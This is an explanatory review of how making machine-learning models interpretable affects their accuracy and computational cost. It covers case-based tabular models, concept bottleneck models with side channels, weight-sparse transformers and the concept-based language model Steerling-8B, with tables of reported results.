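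prediction = *w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₘ*y*ₘ.

Each label *y* is 0 or 1, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Records whose lists are closer to the new case's list get larger weights. In the nearest-neighbour version, the closest *k* records share the weight equally and the others get none. With *k* = 5, a mechanic could see that four of the five most similar motors had worn bearings, and look up their records.

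When the weights are unequal, the researchers use the perplexity of the weights, exp(−sum of *w*·log *w*), to measure how many records a prediction effectively uses. Five equal weights give 5, while weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 2.8. The table shows average results on 55 two-class data sets.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Share of training records effectively used |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL, averaged over 32 variations | 83.33 | – |
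| TabICL, single | 83.05 | – |
| TabICL, retrained like KernelICL but with an ordinary last step | 82.91 | – |
| KernelICL, smoothly decreasing weights | 82.87 | 28.6% |
| KernelICL, nearest neighbours, *k* tuned | 82.79 | 11.9% |
| KernelICL, five nearest neighbours | 81.28 | 0.28% |

The retrained TabICL is the fairest baseline because it differs from KernelICL mainly in the last step. Replacing that step lowered accuracy by at most 0.12 points. But 11.9% of 1,000 training records is still about 119 per prediction, more than anyone is likely to read. Limiting the list to five records lowered accuracy by another 1.5 points. Together, the two changes led to about a tenth more mistakes than the baseline. Miftachov and colleagues call the loss from the new last step negligible and acknowledge that a short enough list lowers accuracy more.

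Even when KernelICL bases a prediction on only five records, people can see which records it used but not why they count as similar, because a large network still calculates the lists of numbers used to compare them. In a diabetes data set, the five records resembled the new patient most closely in blood glucose and body mass index, two known risk factors. KernelICL was right for 75.3% of the 154 test patients, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary nearest-neighbour method that compares the inputs directly, so the network's hidden calculation of similarity contributed to its accuracy.

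### What counts as interpretable, and who bears the cost

KernelICL and a GAM are both interpretable in some sense, but a GAM shows the effect of each input, while KernelICL shows past cases. The size of the measured trade-off depends on which models researchers count as interpretable. Pollack and colleagues treat XGBoost as a black box, while Gambhir and colleagues class ensembles of decision trees as somewhat interpretable. By Gambhir and colleagues' standard, the kidney study compared two models that were at least somewhat interpretable. Breiman gave decision trees his highest mark for interpretability, but they ranked low on the criteria of Kruschel and colleagues, a result that Billa and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Researchers can instead ask users how interpretable they find a model, as *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* did for five common algorithms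 on four data sets.

The tuning budget can change the result as much as the definition. An earlier study found that a neural GAM called IGANN could outperform EBM. Billa and colleagues found that EBM was often better, and they explain that the earlier study had not allowed EBM to use pairs of inputs. In TabArena, tuning and ensembling raised EBM's rating by 90 points. Comparing the tuned and ensembled EBM with CatBoost at its default settings, as in the table above, reduces the apparent gap from 230 points to 140. Tuning limits can also favour black boxes, because restricting a tree to six levels to keep it readable gives up some accuracy before the comparison begins.

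People affected by a model may also judge a loss of accuracy differently from those who run it. The kidney data include 2,738 kidneys of reasonably good quality that nobody transplanted. XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 of them for faster placement, and the Arbitrator 1,920. The difference of 159 kidneys matters to patients on the waiting list, although flagging a kidney does not guarantee a successful transplant.

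In return, doctors can check the Arbitrator's 113 rules instead of thousands of separate predictions. As a trial, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with medical studies. It suggested keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Transplant centres have often refused kidneys from such donors, but recent studies suggest that many of them work well. Accuracy scores don't measure the benefit of correcting these rules, because a prediction is scored as right when it matches what happened in the past.

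## What it costs to redesign a deep network so that its workings can be read

A feature-selection layer changes a network only at its input, so it usually lowers accuracy only slightly but leaves the hidden layers as hard to follow as before. Researchers have to restrict what a network can calculate to make those layers readable, and the published losses in accuracy are often much larger.

### Deciding from named concepts

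In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first turns the raw data into a list of concepts that people have named, such as "whiskers" and "tail" for a photograph of an animal. A second part, often a single linear layer, then uses only those concepts to decide whether the animal is a cat. In a model that diagnoses motor faults, the concepts might be "rhythmic knocking" and "bearing unusually hot", and a mechanic could see which of them the network detected and how much each counted towards the diagnosis. However, a person or another AI model has to label the concepts in the training data.

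Training compares every predicted concept with its label, so the hidden layers can't cancel this restriction as they can cancel a small layer weight. A concept score can still carry extra information in its decimals, for example by being 0.71 instead of 0.72. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, prevent this by rounding each score to 0 or 1.

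Accuracy falls when the list of concepts is incomplete. Suppose half of the motors are worn, and 60% of the worn ones knock while the other 40% run hot without knocking. If "knocking" is the only concept on the list, the model labels the hot, quiet motors as sound and classifies about 80% of all motors correctly. An ordinary network with the same sensors could classify all of them correctly.

### What a side channel gives back and takes away

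A side channel is a connection that carries extra information from the raw data to the final decision, bypassing the concepts. In the motor example, it could pass on the temperature and restore the missing 20 points. The mechanic would see "no knocking" next to the diagnosis "worn", with only an unnamed number to explain the diagnosis. In the extreme case, the final decision depends only on the side channel.

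Debot and Marra measure this dependence by running the model twice on each case, once normally and once with the side channel set to a value that is the same for every case. The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of cases in which the two predictions agree. If 900 of 1,000 motors get the same label both times, the score is 0.9. Penalizing the difference between the two predictions during training makes the model rely less on its side channel.

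The score is easy to understand, but it can be high even when every correct diagnosis of wear comes through the side channel. If only 5% of motors are worn, a model that always answers "sound" without its side channel can still score about 0.95. The margin of error is also wider than Debot and Marra state. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test cases, they give a range of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

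They tested several designs on two collections of images. CelebA contains 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the models judged from facial attributes whether a person was male, young or attractive. The attributes don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the models added two handwritten digits, and the concepts (which digit is in each image) are enough to determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, even on the addition task, where some didn't need to.

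On CelebA, the most accurate linear model without the penalty was right 84.94% of the time, and the most accurate one with it 84.75%. In the first model, many of the largest weights behind the answer "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel neurons. In the second, large weights went to concepts such as grey hair. The penalty greatly improved the explanation and lowered accuracy by 0.19 points. Pushing the models further towards complete independence lowered accuracy more.

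A model may need a side channel even when its list of concepts is complete. For example, if the concepts are "valve open" and "pump running", a linear layer can't detect an XOR fault, which occurs when exactly one of them is true. If the side channel supplies the combinations "valve open, pump off" and "valve closed, pump on", the layer can detect the fault by adding them. The final formula looks simple because the combinations are computed in the side channel, where nobody can read the computation.

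### Choosing among several formulas

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can use any of several sets of formulas, called experts. In the linear version, each expert has one weighted sum of the concepts for each class. A selector network selects an expert based on the raw data.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The researchers created the incomplete versions by withholding concepts. The concept counts for those versions and for CIFAR-10 are calculated from the published formula sizes. The side-channel model represents each concept by lists of numbers that can carry additional information.

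| Data set | Concepts | Ordinary network | Side-channel model | One expert | Two experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals (AWA2) | 85 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.5 |
| Animals, incomplete | 9 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 74.2 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 112 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| Birds, incomplete | 22 | 81.3 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 143 | 87.6 | 87.7 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 85.6 |

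A concept bottleneck identified 50 kinds of animal with no loss of accuracy when it used 85 concepts, but it lost 23 points when it used nine. That loss came from information missing from the nine concepts rather than from the linear formulas, because a neural network that received the same concepts scored only 74.5%. On the complete bird data, a neural network scores 70.4% and the linear formulas score 68.6%, so most of the 13-point loss there comes from the concepts too. Either the 112 concepts don't separate all 200 species, or the network often fails to recognise the concepts in the photographs.

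Adding a second expert recovered nearly all the accuracy lost on the incomplete animal data, although the concepts were the same. The extra information must have come through the selector, which receives the whole photograph and can send two animals that share all nine concepts to different experts. This resembles the selectors that encode an answer in their choice of inputs. De Santis and colleagues regard the predictions as transparent because each formula uses only concepts, but they acknowledge that the selector is a black box. Debot and Marra count the choice among a fixed set of rules as a side channel, so by their definition some of the accuracy was recovered by weakening the explanation.

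The formulas are also long. One expert for the complete bird data contains about 67,000 symbols, or 340 per species, and five experts together contain 89,000. A user could in principle inspect them all, but is more likely to look up one species at a time.

Logical rules are shorter but fail more easily. On the complete bird data, a model that joins concepts with "and" was right less than 1% of the time. If a rule needs 112 concepts and the network gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rule is satisfied in only 0.3% of the cases where it should be. With 22 concepts, it is satisfied in 32% of those cases. The rule-based models did much better on the incomplete data, reaching 61% accuracy.

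### Networks with few connections

Concept bottlenecks make one point in a network readable but leave the layers before it opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the whole calculation easier to follow by removing most of the network's connections. They trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return if a later training step made it large enough.

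With so few connections, a neuron can read only a few signals, so the model has less opportunity to spread one idea over many neurons. To test whether this helps, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. They measured the size of the mechanism behind each task as follows:

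1. Attach an on/off switch to every node, meaning each neuron and each channel through which the layers exchange signals.
2. Train the switches to turn off as many nodes as possible while the model still does the task. A node that is off keeps its average value from the training data.
3. Stop at a fixed level of performance, normally a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
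4. Count the edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

The switches work inside the network as selection gates do at its inputs. The nodes and edges that remain are called a circuit. The sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same loss on the training text. Turning off only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

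The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. An early layer produces one signal that shows where a quotation mark is and another that shows its type. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model needs it.

The researchers found that the model estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability. Predicting a mistake in advance is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit, since a small circuit can still be baffling.

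Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day, and the team picked the three circuits it studied because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of comparable capability, both to train and to use. They expect better methods to reduce this, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. Keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also an unsolved problem.

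A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights instead of whole circuits. It covers the coding model and two models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary, with another ordinary language model as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually in the sparse models, but not in the ordinary ones. This supports the claim that sparsity makes a model's parts clearer as well as fewer.

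The method may take fewer resources when it is used to explain existing models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's signals, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. The effect was weaker in a test on a different task. The ordinary model keeps its efficiency, as with a post-hoc selection layer, but this approach still requires training the sparse one.

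### A language model that adds up concepts

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts language models designed to be interpretable by five principles, including alignment with human concepts and sparsity. The largest published test of the concept approach comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. Just before the output, it splits its internal state into three parts:

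state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

An automatic system collected 33,732 named concepts from millions of documents, and the model develops 101,196 unnamed ones in training. The output layer is linear, so the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts.

The remainder is a side channel, and removing it lowers accuracy, as usual. In a smaller trial model, accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible of four continuations, fell from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing gives 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its lead over chance. Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the remainder. In the main model before instruction training, concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to a word's score, measured by size. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read is smaller.

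Madsen and colleagues trained series of small models with and without concepts to measure how the concepts affect performance. For ordinary models that predict the next word, the loss was proportional to *C*^(−0.060), where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. With concepts, the exponent was −0.070. Doubling the computation therefore lowered the loss by 4.1% without concepts and 4.7% with them. The researchers conclude that interpretability causes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty.

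The results are evidence against a growing penalty, but they don't imply a fixed difference in loss. Taken literally, the difference between exponents would improve the concept models' relative position by 7% with every thousandfold increase in computation. Madsen and colleagues doubt that this advantage would last. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, so the concept part makes up 89% of the smallest model and only about 4% of Steerling-8B. That large share makes the smallest concept models do badly, so the later improvement looks steeper. Steerling-8B also used about 760 times as much computation as the largest models without concepts, so the penalty at its size is an extrapolation.

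The team's curve for concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. The gap of 0.11 measures the error of the forecast, not the difference between Steerling-8B and an ordinary model.

The comparison with other companies' models is less controlled. The table gives average scores in percent on seven tests before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and on a partly different set of six tests afterwards.

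| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the six other models. Afterwards, it scored 26% below the average of the five models still in the comparison. Madsen and colleagues call it competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation. That is reasonable for the results before instruction training, when Steerling-8B beat two models that had used more computation, but generous for the results afterwards.

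The models also differ in their training data and design, so neither column isolates the concepts' effect on accuracy. Steerling-8B fills in hidden words in blocks of text, as LLaDA does, while most of the others write one word after another. Its developers also hid too many words late in the main training run, which lowered its scores on knowledge questions until further training recovered much of the loss. A fair test would train the same model with and without the concepts, using the same data and the same amount of computation.

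### Accuracy, loss and computation

The three redesigns seem to invite a league table, but the researchers held different things equal.

| Redesign | Held equal or similar | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| Linear concept experts, incomplete bird data | Data | 27 accuracy points lower with one expert, 12 with five |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Loss on the training text | 100 to 1,000 times as much computation |
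| Steerling-8B before instruction training | Number of weights | 6 points below the average of models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation |

A curve relating computation to loss can be used to convert a difference in one into a difference in the other. With the exponent of −0.060 for ordinary language models, cutting the computation to a hundredth multiplies the loss by 100^0.060, or 1.32, and cutting it to a thousandth multiplies the loss by 1.51. So if a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary one, its loss at equal computation would be roughly 32% to 51% higher. This is only an illustration, because Madsen and colleagues fitted their curve to web text and Gao and colleagues trained on Python code.

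Even two losses may not be comparable. Researchers can only estimate the loss of a model that fills in hidden words, and the estimate depends on how many words the test hides. When Madsen and colleagues applied four estimation methods to the same models, the lowest loss that the models could theoretically reach ranged from 1.9 to 3.4. Loss is even harder to translate into accuracy. The masking schedule that looked slightly better by loss in their small trials later made the full model worse at answering knowledge questions.

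The drawbacks also fall on different people. A company pays for extra training once and for extra computation at every use, while a wrong diagnosis harms the owner of the motor. The designs provide different kinds of explanation, so the one with the fewest drawbacks may not give users the kind they need. A concept model explains each prediction in familiar words, whereas a sparse circuit shows the exact mechanism, but so far only for simple tasks.

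### Picking a point or moving the curve

For any one method, a researcher can plot the best accuracy available at each degree of interpretability. Most settings only select a point on this curve. For example, a stronger penalty on the side channel or fewer nonzero weights makes the model easier to interpret but somewhat less accurate. A better design can raise the whole curve, so that the model is more accurate at the same degree of interpretability.

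On MNIST-Addition, for example, the models with simple decision rules were accurate if they depended on their side channels and inaccurate if they didn't. Debot and Marra then gave one of these models rules taken from a decision tree, and it became almost perfectly accurate and almost completely independent of its side channel. The apparent trade-off came from how the model learned its rules.

The linear models' failure on the same task also depends on their design, because they gave a separate yes-or-no answer for every possible sum. This creates the same obstacle as with the valve and the pump. For the sum 1, the model has to accept 0 + 1 and 1 + 0 but reject 0 + 0 and 1 + 1. If the two digits are *a* and *b*, a linear model could instead give each possible sum *s* the score 2*s*(*a* + *b*) − *s*² and choose the sum with the highest score. It would always be right if it read the digits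 correctly.

The choice of which mathematical operations a model's formulas can contain can matter just as much. De Santis and colleagues let users make this choice for a model that predicted a pendulum's horizontal position from a picture.

| Allowed operations | Average error | Symbols in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| + and − | 3.80 | 3 |
| +, − and × | 2.12 | 19 |
| Also sine, exponential and others | 0.46 | 6 |
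| Neural network in place of the formula | 0.46 | 706 |

When sines were allowed, the method found a formula close to the true one, 8·sin(angle) + 10. The formula it found was as accurate as the neural network, more accurate than either formula without sines, and shorter than the one that used multiplication. Interpretability therefore reduces accuracy here only for readers who don't know trigonometry.

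Gao and colleagues made weight-sparse transformers wider, increasing the total number of weights but keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. The models became more capable and their circuits became smaller. The same number of connections was spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer of them, and they could form in more places during training. A plot of capability against circuit size shows this improvement but not the extra computation that a wider model needs.
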